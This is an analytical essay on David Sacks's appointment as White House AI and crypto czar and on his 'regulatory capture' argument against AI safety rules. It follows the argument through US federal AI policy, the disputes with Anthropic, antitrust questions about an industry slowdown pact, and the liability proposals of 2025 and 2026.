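On 8 July, a week before their convention, the Republicans released a platform promising to repeal Biden's AI order. Broadband Breakfast's *GOP 2024 Platform Talks Tech* (2024) reported that the platform also pledged to undo Democratic policies on crypto. The platform called the AI order dangerous because it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". In its place, the party supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

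In Iowa, Trump had complained about censorship, and by July the party was also complaining that the order hindered innovation. The dinner took place between the two, so investors may have had some influence on the wording. But many people who had never heard of the podcast thought the order would slow innovation, and the party did not accuse Biden in its platform of protecting OpenAI or Google. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, objected to the use of presidential power. He said in the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree". That objection would apply equally to an order that helped startups.

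Sacks spoke at the convention in Milwaukee on 15 July, the day Trump chose Vance as his running mate. He had about six and a half minutes in prime time. He accused Biden of provoking Russia's invasion of Ukraine with talk of expanding NATO, called Biden's policy on Israel incoherent and warned of a third world war. According to Mediaite's *Pro-Trump Entrepreneur David Sacks Brutally Roasted for ‘Bombing’ in RNC Speech* (2024), he paused several times for applause that did not come. The conservative site Hot Air (2024) liked the speech better and quoted his claim that Democratic rule had turned San Francisco's streets into "a cesspool of open encampments and open drug use".

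Neither outlet reported anything about AI in the speech. It was Sacks's best chance that year to put the incumbent-protection argument to the whole party, but he seems to have talked about foreign policy and crime instead. A convention speech has to suit its audience, and few delegates would have had views on model licensing. Still, the speech makes it harder to believe that Trump's circle knew Sacks mainly as a critic of AI rules.

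### The announcement and the post

After the election, the hosts talked about crypto at length. Speak AI's *Trump's market impact* summarizes a November episode in which they discussed the rise in Bitcoin and Trump's plan to replace Gary Gensler, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Sacks said that month that Gensler's days of "terrifying crypto companies" were nearly over. He also praised a bill that would have moved regulation of some digital assets to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the industry's preferred regulator.

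Trump announced the appointment in *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump* (2024). He wrote that Sacks would guide policy on AI and cryptocurrency and make America "the clear global leader in both areas". Sacks would also "safeguard Free Speech online, and steer us away from Big Tech bias and censorship", and work on a legal framework to give the crypto industry "the clarity it has been asking for". Trump did not mention AI risk, Biden's order, licences or regulatory capture.

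The announcement gave crypto its own sentence but mentioned AI only together with crypto. Its phrase about Big Tech refers to the complaint that large platforms suppress conservative opinions. That is separate from the podcast's complaint about incumbents, since a company could stop removing political posts and still lobby for AI licences.

Trump's announcement didn't mention regulatory capture, but such announcements are short and promotional, so the omission is weak evidence about whether the argument influenced the appointment. The announcement did mention PayPal and the price Microsoft paid for Yammer, and it called All-In "the top podcast in Tech".

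As a White House adviser, Sacks would have no legal authority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI, Crypto Czar Faces ‘Tough Job’ to Promote Industries* (2024). He could propose policies and argue for them, but unlike the head of an agency, he couldn't issue regulations. His influence would depend on whether Trump and the agencies listened to him.

The job was also part-time. Sacks would be a special government employee, a temporary official who may work at most 130 days a year, with or without pay. That is roughly half of a full-time job, and in that time he was also supposed to lead the president's council of science and technology advisers. Lai and Lowenkron (2024), in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*, reported that he did not have to sell his investments, though the usual conflict-of-interest rules applied.

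These terms seem to have suited Sacks. He had said on All-In that a "key man" clause in his firm's legal documents would probably rule out a full-time position, though he might consider an advisory one. Such clauses typically let a fund's investors stop new investments if a named partner no longer gives the fund enough time. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2024) reported the remark and quoted a Craft Ventures spokeswoman as saying that he would stay at the firm.

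Trump created a new position that Sacks could accept without leaving his company, and gave it the two subjects that Sacks's friends and donors cared most about. The job looks built around him, which makes his relationships a more likely explanation for the appointment than a search for the most capable critic of AI licensing.

### Five explanations for the choice

Sacks's fundraising is the best-documented reason for his appointment. Bloomberg Government described him as one of Trump's most prominent Silicon Valley supporters and credited him with a key role in raising money from technology donors. But Palihapitiya hosted the same fundraising dinner, explained his support on the same podcast and got no comparable post, though he may not have wanted one. The dinner probably made Trump grateful to both men, so something else must explain why only Sacks went to Washington. The fundraising explanation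 would be stronger if it turned out that most of Trump's large technology donors received jobs, and weaker if it turned out that Trump had promised Sacks a role before the dinner.

Crypto policy explains half of Sacks's title. Trump had made his promise to the industry at Sacks's home, and the new czar was meant to give the industry direct access to the White House. But Sacks was not the obvious candidate. His firm, Craft, was better known for investing in business software, though it had a few crypto holdings such as BitGo and Bitwise. If Trump had wanted only a champion for crypto, he could have picked someone who ran a crypto company, and two such people had been at the dinner. He had also just nominated Paul Atkins, a crypto advocate, to lead the Securities and Exchange Commission, where Atkins would have legal powers that Sacks lacked. Evidence that crypto executives had asked for Sacks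 by name would make the crypto explanation considerably stronger.

Sacks's friendships gave him an advantage over most other donors. He had worked with Elon Musk at PayPal and invested in SpaceX, and in December 2024 Musk was one of the most influential people around Trump. In *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar*, Nover calls the two men close friends. Sacks was also close to Vance, himself a former investor. These ties help explain why Trump chose Sacks over Palihapitiya, but reports at the time did not say that Musk or Vance had recommended him. An account from a member of the transition team could confirm a recommendation, or count against one if that person remembered Trump making the choice alone.

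Sacks himself attributed his appointment at least partly to the podcast, later saying that he had not expected to enter government until Trump came on the show. It gave Trump a friendly interview with a large audience of founders and investors, and Trump mentioned it when he announced the appointment. But all four hosts shared that audience, so its size alone can't explain why Trump picked Sacks. More plausibly, the podcast and the dinner both helped, by giving Trump several long conversations with Sacks in a single month.

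Sacks had been accusing AI companies of seeking regulatory capture since May 2023, and by December 2024 Trump needed someone to replace an AI policy he had promised to scrap. Sacks had opposed licences for eighteen months, so he was a natural fit. But Trump had made the promise without him, and the capture argument does not appear in the reports of the interview or the convention speech, or in the announcement. Nor was Trump consistently sceptical about the danger of AI. Bloomberg Government noted that he had expressed both awe at its power and concern about its possible harms.

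On the available evidence, Sacks's fundraising and friendships explain most of why he was appointed, and his argument about AI safety rules is at best one reason nobody objected. A transition memo citing his warnings about incumbents would change this assessment, as would evidence that Trump's team had rejected another well-connected investor for supporting AI safety rules.

### How people took the news

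The other hosts were delighted by Sacks's appointment. They had already recorded that week's episode without him when the news came out, so Calacanis and Friedberg added an introduction, which appears in the machine transcript in Speak AI's *New SEC Chair, Bitcoin, xAI Supercomputer, UnitedHealth CEO murder*. Friedberg said he was "super thrilled" and looked forward to having the podcast's science segment in the White House. Calacanis offered to serve his country if asked. Neither man mentioned AI regulation in the introduction, which lasted about a minute and a half.

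They returned to the subject on 20 December with Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, who had supported the Democrats that year and so had no partisan reason to praise Sacks. Levie called Sacks "a strong pick" for AI and said the country needed someone with a "deregulation, anti regulation bent" at this stage of the technology. He was indifferent about crypto.

Friedberg then asked Levie what he had thought of Biden's proposals and California's SB 1047. Levie had opposed the California bill, partly because he did not want fifty states making their own rules. He also thought the bill treated progress in AI as inherently risky, and he worried that Mark Zuckerberg might not release the next version of Llama if Meta faced that much liability. He was milder about Biden, saying the executive order "didn't have a lot of teeth" and praising Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser,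 as technically strong and not inclined to overregulate.

Levie and Sacks would both vote against SB 1047, but their reasons for wanting light rules are hard to reconcile. Sacks's argument treats the leading companies as a threat. Levie said that everyone was benefiting from "an incredibly competitive market between 5 or 6 players", and he wanted the government to leave those companies alone and let them run as fast as possible.

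According to the timings in Speak AI's *DOGE kills its first bill, Zuck vs OpenAI, Google’s AI comeback*, the conversation about Sacks's new role included less than four minutes on AI and nearly nine on crypto. Palihapitiya advised Sacks to begin with stablecoins, digital tokens that an issuer backs with a dollar each. He hoped they would provide "real competition" for Visa, Mastercard and American Express, whose networks cost merchants about 3 percent of a sale. This point about credit cards was the closest anyone came to the argument about incumbents. Calacanis wanted some additional rules for crypto, including identity checks on customers and a test for people to take before making risky investments.

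Investors and founders elsewhere were also pleased. Bloomberg Government reported that people saw the appointment as a win for them, if a Washington outsider could make the role work. Sam Altman, whom Sacks had accused of going straight for regulatory capture, congratulated him publicly. His message is weak evidence of what OpenAI thought, because a company in its position would have congratulated almost anyone Trump chose.

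In July, months before Sacks's appointment, Time reported that the platform's promise to repeal Biden's order worried some AI experts. Trump's victory had already made the repeal likely, so people who wanted federal safety rules mainly learned from the appointment that the person advising on what came next thought such rules helped the companies they were meant to restrain.

### Whether the argument made Sacks acceptable

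Opposing AI rules, at least in public, was probably close to a requirement for Sacks's post. Someone who had endorsed California's SB 1047 would have been an odd choice for the job of replacing Biden's AI order, which was much milder than that bill. Trump did accept allies with other views on AI. Musk had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and had said that California should probably pass SB 1047, but he was not in charge of AI policy.

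Sacks could have met that requirement without mentioning incumbents, by arguing that regulation would help China, that Biden's order threatened free speech, or that government does most things badly. Many people around Trump already believed all of this. On the episode that Calacanis and Friedberg had recorded before the announcement, their guests, the investors Gavin Baker and Joe Lonsdale, wanted to cut federal rules of every kind. Baker suggested that each regulation should expire after five years unless the government renewed it. People with these views don't need a theory of regulatory capture to oppose an AI licence.

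The argument may have helped with a different part of the coalition. Many Republicans were angry with large technology companies, as Trump's line about "Big Tech bias and censorship" reflects. A venture capitalist who asked them to leave AI alone could easily have looked like another industry lobbyist. Sacks could tell them that the big companies wanted AI rules, so a Republican could oppose the rules and Big Tech at the same time. Vance had said something similar in the Senate that summer, so at least one senior member of the coalition liked the idea. He had been hearing from several investors who opposed AI regulation, and Andreessen Horowitz was lobbying for the same cause.

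This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly that it is consistent with the known facts. Confirming it would require finding Republicans who distrusted Silicon Valley but accepted Sacks because of what he said about incumbents. If they accepted him because he had raised $12 million, or because Musk and Vance vouched for him, the argument was only a convenient justification afterwards.

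### What Sacks did with the job

There is better evidence that Sacks kept making the argument in office. In November 2025, eleven months after his appointment was announced, he described a "regulatory capture playbook" on a16z's podcast. The firm's summary of the conversation also calls open source "America's secret weapon".

But an official can repeat an argument for years without basing his decisions on it. Trump revoked Biden's order soon after taking office in January 2025, which was the administration's first important act on AI. He had promised to do so in Iowa a year earlier, so Sacks deserves little credit or blame for it. According to Speak AI's *Trump's First Week*, Sacks was back on All-In as czar by 25 January, in an episode that also covered the new president's executive actions.

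Sacks's investments complicate the question further. A man with hundreds of technology holdings would tend to favour light regulation whether or not he worried about incumbents, and so would an ordinary conservative with no investments.

The only way to tell whether the argument itself mattered is to look at decisions where someone who believed it would act differently from a general opponent of regulation. A general opponent would be satisfied with exempting both OpenAI and a startup from the same rule. Someone who took the incumbent-protection argument seriously would also defend open models when the leading labs wanted limits on them, and would resist any system of government permission, even a voluntary one that the largest companies had agreed to.

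## The argument in federal policy, 2025 to 2026

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, three days later. He told agencies to undo anything they had done under Biden's order that might hold back American dominance in AI, and he called for systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He also gave Sacks and two other advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The new order contains nothing about incumbents or regulatory capture.

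Sacks defended the revocation by pointing to China. On 27 January, with investors alarmed by a cheap and capable open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, he posted that Biden had hamstrung American companies with his order without asking whether China would do the same. Any opponent of regulation could have made that point. DeepSeek would also have been a good example for his older argument that safety rules protect incumbents, since a little-known company had come close to OpenAI's best work and released its model for free.

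### The action plan and open models

The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Sacks co-signed, owed more to the podcast. The first advantage listed in its section on open models was that startups can use them "without being dependent on a closed model provider". The AI Action Plan also noted that a company wanting a lot of computing power must often sign a long contract with a big cloud provider, which many startups cannot afford. It proposed a financial market for computing power, like those for other commodities.

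This section addresses competition between large and small companies and favours the small ones, so it reflects more than a dislike of regulation. But it contains only half of the incumbent-protection argument, because the signatories did not claim that safety rules serve the leading labs. They left the choice between open and closed release to each developer. Their second reason for wanting American open models was that other countries might otherwise build on Chinese ones.

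America's AI Action Plan also called for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models for national security risks. This attracted less notice at the time, but federal testing of new models became a central issue a year later. In his statement when the White House released the plan, Sacks talked about winning the AI race, protecting American workers and avoiding "Orwellian" uses of AI, but did not mention regulatory capture.

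### Overriding the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The moratorium would have applied equally to startups and Google. Anthropic called it "too blunt", according to PYMNTS. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. While Congress was debating the moratorium, Sacks used his main discussion of the subject on All-In to attack the donors behind the campaign for AI rules.

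His own argument only partly supports a moratorium like this. Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems applies to many companies that merely use AI to make decisions about hiring or loans, so blocking it would help small firms. But a safety law with a high threshold applies almost entirely to the leading labs, so blocking it mostly helps OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Someone mainly worried about incumbents would have treated the two kinds of law differently.

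In an order of 11 December 2025, Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. His main reasons were that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups", that some states were forcing companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws reached beyond state borders.

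The first reason is Sacks's point about fixed costs, which is fair because a company with two lawyers will struggle to follow fifty different laws. An earlier draft, leaked in November, went further, with a sentence attributing state laws partly to people pursuing a fear-based strategy of regulatory capture. Sacks had written nearly the same thing about Anthropic a month before. The sentence was not in the version Trump signed.

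On the podcast, the case for overriding the states relied more on the second reason. WordSpike, a site with machine-made summaries of episodes, describes a late-2025 discussion in which speakers warned that Democratic states would use anti-discrimination laws to insert their politics into models nationwide. The speakers wanted Republicans to use the Constitution's commerce clause to create a single national market. The summary does not attribute these points to particular hosts.

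| Policy | Incumbent-protection argument in the text | How Sacks or the show defended it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 order | Absent | Competition with China |
| July 2025 Action Plan | Partly, in the section on open models | Winning the AI race, protecting workers |
| 2025 moratorium | Absent | Attacks on the donors behind AI rules |
| December 2025 order | Partly, in the line on start-ups | One national market, political bias in state laws |

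The WordSpike summary also covers a case in which Sacks did reject an idea from a leading lab. OpenAI's finance chief had suggested that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for data centre financing, then withdrew the remark. Sacks posted that there would be no federal bailout for AI, and pointed to the number of companies with competitive frontier models. This was consistent with his view of incumbents, though most free-market conservatives would have done the same.

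### From the frontier labs to Anthropic

In 2023 Sacks complained about Altman and, by extension, any lab that might welcome a licence. By October 2025 he was concentrating on Anthropic, prompted by the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" by Jack Clark, the company's head of policy. According to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), Clark argued that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity, and that they would have to face the threat before learning to "tame it and live together".

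Sacks replied the next day with his line about a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". He also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", Pietsch reported. That is hard to believe, because state legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, on subjects such as faked videos, hiring software and chatbots for children. Anthropic did influence California's safety bills, but those were a small part of the total, and the Colorado law that Trump singled out in December does not concern catastrophic risks.

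Clark called the attack "perplexing". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* quotes him as saying that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who had worked with Sacks at PayPal, also defended Anthropic. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei published a rebuttal a week after the first exchange, claiming common ground with Vice President Vance.

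Amodei argued in that statement that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense. This is a good answer for the thousands of companies that build products on Claude, but not for the few that train their own models or build on open ones, which are the companies Sacks thought a permission system would shut out. Anthropic can want its startup customers to prosper and still welcome less competition from these other companies.

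Sacks gave his fullest account of the theory in November, to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz on the podcast of their firm, a16z. The firm attributes the "playbook" to "certain AI companies", but only one large lab was an obvious candidate, because OpenAI was lobbying against state rules that autumn.

This makes the narrower target defensible, since it would be odd to accuse OpenAI of seeking rules it was trying to stop. Narrowing the target also turned an argument about market structure largely into one about a single company's lobbying. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in October 2025 and Anthropic $183 billion, so someone looking for the strongest incumbent would not have started with Anthropic. Anthropic stood out for its politics. It had opposed the moratorium and endorsed SB 53, and PYMNTS points out that Amodei had publicly supported Kamala Harris.

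### Sacks leaves, and the government starts testing

Sacks gave up the czar's post on 26 March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which gives advice but cannot make rules. Friedberg also joined the council, according to the notes to All-In Podcast's *Anthropic's Generational Run, OpenAI Panics, AI Moats, Meta Loses Lawsuits* (2026), so two of the podcast's four hosts now advised the president.

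On that episode Sacks stated his objection to Anthropic more precisely than before. MRC Free Speech America quotes him saying that the company wanted "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models". Under such a regime, a developer would need permission to release a new model, and a chipmaker would need it to sell AI processors anywhere in the world. He called this "excessively heavy-handed".

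Within about three months the administration had something like a permission system for models, without a law behind it. In June it temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that by July both OpenAI's and Anthropic's most powerful new models had received the government's go-ahead before wide release, which would have been "unthinkable just months ago". *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), which summarizes reporting by Politico, says executives who had backed Trump's promise of deregulation were complaining that his improvised controls were worse than anything Biden had proposed.

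Sacks's departure does not explain all of this. The models had become much better at breaking into computers, and any administration might have reacted. But the need for permission, which Sacks had warned about for three years, arose under the president he had worked for.

An informal system also suits incumbents better than a written one. A new company can at least find out what a published rule requires. When approval depends on a conversation with the White House, companies with contacts there, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have an advantage.

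That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic also behaved as Bill Gurley had predicted in 2023. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies, fierce rivals for customers, agreed in Washington that policymakers should worry about powerful open-weight models. Closed labs would benefit from more scrutiny of open ones, and Sacks was among those who objected. In 2024 the large labs had mostly resisted rules that applied to themselves, but here they were warning about a product that undercuts theirs. This is some of the best evidence for Sacks's argument, though the warnings may still be correct.

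On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the government to support an international effort to control the speed of automated AI research. The All-In hosts spent part of their next episode on whether the letter reflected sincere concern or a strategy of regulatory capture, according to StationLM's *Chip Stocks Crash, $20B Fund Margin Called, Frontier Labs* (2026).

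### A "DMV for AI"

The August dispute began when Gavin Baker, an investor, said on All-In that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Kahn reports that Sacks, who had called the supposed vision "hubristic", later pointed out that Amodei himself had not addressed the claim.

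Amodei did address the larger charge, in a long post on 15 August. Silicon Valley, he wrote, uses a shorthand in which regulation means capture and capture means concentrated power. He thought this underrated what fair institutions can do, and compared them to courts, which may be stuffy but protect weak people better than a mob does. Amodei went on to say that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He gave three kinds of example:

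- SB 53 and SB 1047, which he said "completely exempt" companies below a certain revenue or training cost.
- Testing by CAISI and the White House, where Anthropic wanted stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones.
- The pacing letter, which in Anthropic's preferred version would slow the best models and leave those catching up alone.

The first is slightly overstated, because SB 53 still puts light reporting duties on smaller developers of very large models. The other two are better evidence, since a company trying to keep out challengers would not ask for them to face easier tests. However, both depend on details that Congress or an agency would settle later.

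Amodei also denied that regulation was the main reason for concentration in AI. Models improve as developers spend more on computing power, which favours whoever has the most chips. In his view, open models help only a little because people still need chips to run them. He accepted that the public distrusts the industry but did not think warnings had caused it. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, quotes him conceding that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

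The practical disagreement was about whether to create a new regulator. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested a body like FINRA, the brokerage regulator, and Amodei supported the idea. Sacks called it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that American models would wait for approval while China's did not. He wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI was too powerful to distribute, whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize".

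Sacks had a point about FINRA. It is a private body, but the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it, and a brokerage that deals with the public generally has to join. FINRA oversaw about 5,000 firms in 2007 and about 3,300 in 2023. Compliance costs probably account for some of that fall, along with the financial crisis and the move to online trading. But FINRA mainly licenses brokers and polices their conduct, and it does not test each new investment before it is sold. A body that examined every model before release would be closer to the Food and Drug Administration, which Sacks also used as a comparison.

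The length of the queue would depend on how many models the rule covered. If it covered twenty frontier models a year and each took two weeks to test, one team could do the work in forty weeks, but no agency could keep up with every fine-tuned model that people post online. Kahn adds that China has constraints too, since its rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than those in the United States. That is true, though labelling takes a developer much less time than a safety review.

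On the 21 August episode of All-In, Sacks made a better argument, about open models. He called the proposal a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", as Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reported. He argued that the industry would first adopt voluntary standards and testing, and Congress would then write them into law. Regulators would apply the same standards to open and closed models for the sake of fairness. But the publisher of an open model cannot monitor it, roll it back or withdraw it, so a standard that required any of these would in effect ban open models.

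Amodei doesn't fully answer this in his post. He wanted to "leave room" for open models and to test them when they came near the frontier, but he did not explain what should happen to one that failed. If a closed model failed, its developer could still release it with extra monitoring, but an open model that failed might never be released. Legislators can avoid part of the problem through drafting, as they did in SB 1047 by limiting the shutdown duty to copies a developer controlled. But the government would still have to decide whether to allow the release of an open model that could help someone make a weapon.

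Sacks instead wanted companies to coordinate on safety publicly, through papers, conferences and open standards. Summify's automated summary also mentions a body modelled on the Motion Picture Association, the industry group that rates films without reporting to the government. Shortform's automated summary lists Elon Musk among the supporters of the FINRA plan, but Summify's says he preferred the film model.

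One of the hosts' complaints was unfair. According to Shortform, they criticized Amodei for ignoring the accusation of regulatory capture for 18 months and then answering Baker immediately. Amodei had published a rebuttal to Sacks ten months earlier.

The other hosts' views were by now much closer to Sacks's than they had been in 2023. Palihapitiya, who had once wanted thoughtful oversight, warned that foreign investment in the United States could "go off of a cliff" if rules became too restrictive. He also praised open models for letting outsiders read their "thinking tokens", the text a model produces while it works through a problem. That access helps anyone checking a model's behaviour, and would help a regulator just as much. Calacanis concentrated on data centres, and thought voters opposed them because the benefits seemed to go to the rich.

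Friedberg predicted that AI systems would soon improve themselves without human help, and that labs would then move wherever the rules were lightest, since they would need only chips, electricity and a connection. That understates the difficulty of moving, because a frontier lab needs an enormous quantity of chips, and Washington already restricts where companies can sell the best ones. The prediction is also an odd argument against regulation, because if AI systems are about to improve themselves faster than anyone can supervise, the people asking for a slowdown have a stronger case than he allowed.

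### Could the companies just slow down?

In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic, which drew new attention to the subject. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". Even if it was, Coxon could have been right about the danger. Sacks told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

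His main reply was a challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that they were the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, sets out his conditions. He said the companies should stop asking for an approval process, because product liability and the market already disciplined them. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes another condition in full: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." Conservative outlets praised the argument, and Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, treated it as decisive.

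It is a good challenge, and parts of it hold up.

No American law requires a lab to train its next model, so a company can pause on its own. OpenAI did so after the Hugging Face break-in, and some of its largest runs were still on hold in August. It is fair to ask Sacks's question of a company that says its own work might end the world and continues at full speed.

The companies' answer is that stopping alone achieves little. Suppose four labs are each about to take a step with an independent 2 percent chance of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is

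1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 7.8 percent.

If one lab stops and the others continue, the chance is 1 − 0.98^3, or about 5.9 percent. The lab has given up its business to remove about a quarter of the danger. If both companies Sacks addressed were to stop, the chance would fall to 4.0 percent. That large reduction supports his view that the leaders could do a lot by themselves. But they would have to stop together, and neither could be sure that the other had stopped. The rest of the field would also catch up eventually.

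**What antitrust law allows.** The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. A company that decides by itself to slow down has made no agreement, so the Act's ban doesn't apply. Rivals that agree to hold back better products face much more legal risk, because courts usually treat a deal to limit output as illegal in itself. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous, and AI companies would have to argue more or less the same thing.

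Sacks gave risky legal advice when he told two competitors to "agree" and said they needed no waiver, though he may have meant that each should decide separately. On 18 September, within days of his post, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that a slowdown would harm paying customers.

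Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the four plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement, since four executives can hold the same opinion without one. The case may fail, but it makes the companies' worry about antitrust law harder to dismiss as a pretence.

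AI companies have safer options than a pact. They can usually share safety research and write technical standards together, as Sacks recommended, provided they don't use the meetings to fix prices or output. They can ask the Justice Department how it would view a particular plan, although its answer would not stop a private lawsuit. They can also lobby together. In a 1961 case about railways that had campaigned jointly for laws against truckers, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not cover joint efforts to influence legislation.

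Antitrust law therefore makes it safer for worried companies to ask Washington for a rule than to make a deal among themselves, but Sacks wants them to make a deal. Some critics on the left shared his suspicion of an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for a waiver a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to release products could easily use those talks to protect their profits. A waiver limited to named safety measures, with officials present at the discussions, would carry less risk than a general one.

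American product liability is mostly state law. An injured person normally has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In 2025, though, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product claim over a chatbot to proceed after a teenager's death. Sacks's approach could work reasonably well for harms like that one, where the victim and the company are known.

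It works much less well for the harms that SB 1047 was about. Many courts do not allow a product claim for purely financial losses, and a cyberattack may cause few other losses. The company can also blame the criminal who misused its model. Cases often take years, and a court that took four years to reach a verdict would be ruling on an obsolete model. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that governments should hurry because, in four years, models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at big AI companies.

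The largest problem is that a company cannot pay more than it has. The most it can expect to lose is

chance of disaster × the smaller of (the damage, the company's worth).

If a company worth $965 billion, as Anthropic was in May 2026, has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $9.65 billion. Fear of lawsuits would therefore give it less than a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage, and no incentive to prevent damage beyond the amount that would bankrupt it. Lawsuits would also be impossible after a disaster that killed everyone.

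Sacks's position on liability is also awkward, because he wanted state courts to discipline AI companies but spent 2025 trying to stop state legislatures from regulating them. The two positions can be reconciled, since the same liability rules apply to chatbots as to other products, while AI laws vary from state to state. But liability can also produce a patchwork, because juries in different states may reach different verdicts.

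Constantin compares his proposal with European law, which will apply strict product liability to software from 9 December 2026, so an injured person will not have to prove that the developer was careless. But the European Union uses liability alongside regulation, and its AI Act imposes duties on the developers of the largest models.

### What the administration did in the autumn

At first Trump sided with Sacks. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence in Washington". Two weeks after the "hoax" remark, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. On 4 October he announced the "Super Intelligence Force", the task force under Jay Clayton. By early November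 he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not put the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei asked Congress to go well beyond voluntary commitments: require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor, but he opposed a general pause. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the ideas had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios reported on 2 December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture".

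The charge has more substance here than it did against SB 53, because a government that can block training is handing out permission, as Altman's licensing agency would have done in 2023. Whether the plan would protect the leaders depends largely on how Congress wrote the waiting period. Say that a challenger is 180 days behind and that the leader has to wait 75. If the rule applies only to whoever has the best model, the challenger keeps working and the gap shrinks to

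180 − 75 = 105 days.

If the rule applies to everyone who reaches a given level of ability, the challenger also has to wait 75 days when it gets there, and the gap returns to 180 days. Anthropic loses some of its lead under the first version. The second delays Anthropic but protects its position, and the challenger has less revenue to support itself while it waits. In August Amodei had said he preferred to leave alone companies that were catching up, as the first version does. But officials worried about danger would have good reason to choose the second, since a model isn't any safer because another company reached the same level first.

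By then Sacks's suspicion was common. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted an Axios column about companies begging for limits, and the site's editor added that perhaps they just wanted to "cement their market position and block new competitors".

On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Reuters reported that the task force would set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. All six companies are very large, and the commitments require nothing of startups. The commitments also resemble the first stage of the Trojan horse Sacks described in August, because they involve voluntary standards and outside checks that a later Congress could make compulsory.

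The auditors create a risk of capture too. Each company will apparently choose its own, and an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. In September Sacks had questioned the independence of METR, one of the few organizations with experience of this work. If his concern is justified, publicly funded testers would be one remedy, but they would have to work for the kind of agency he has opposed since 2023.
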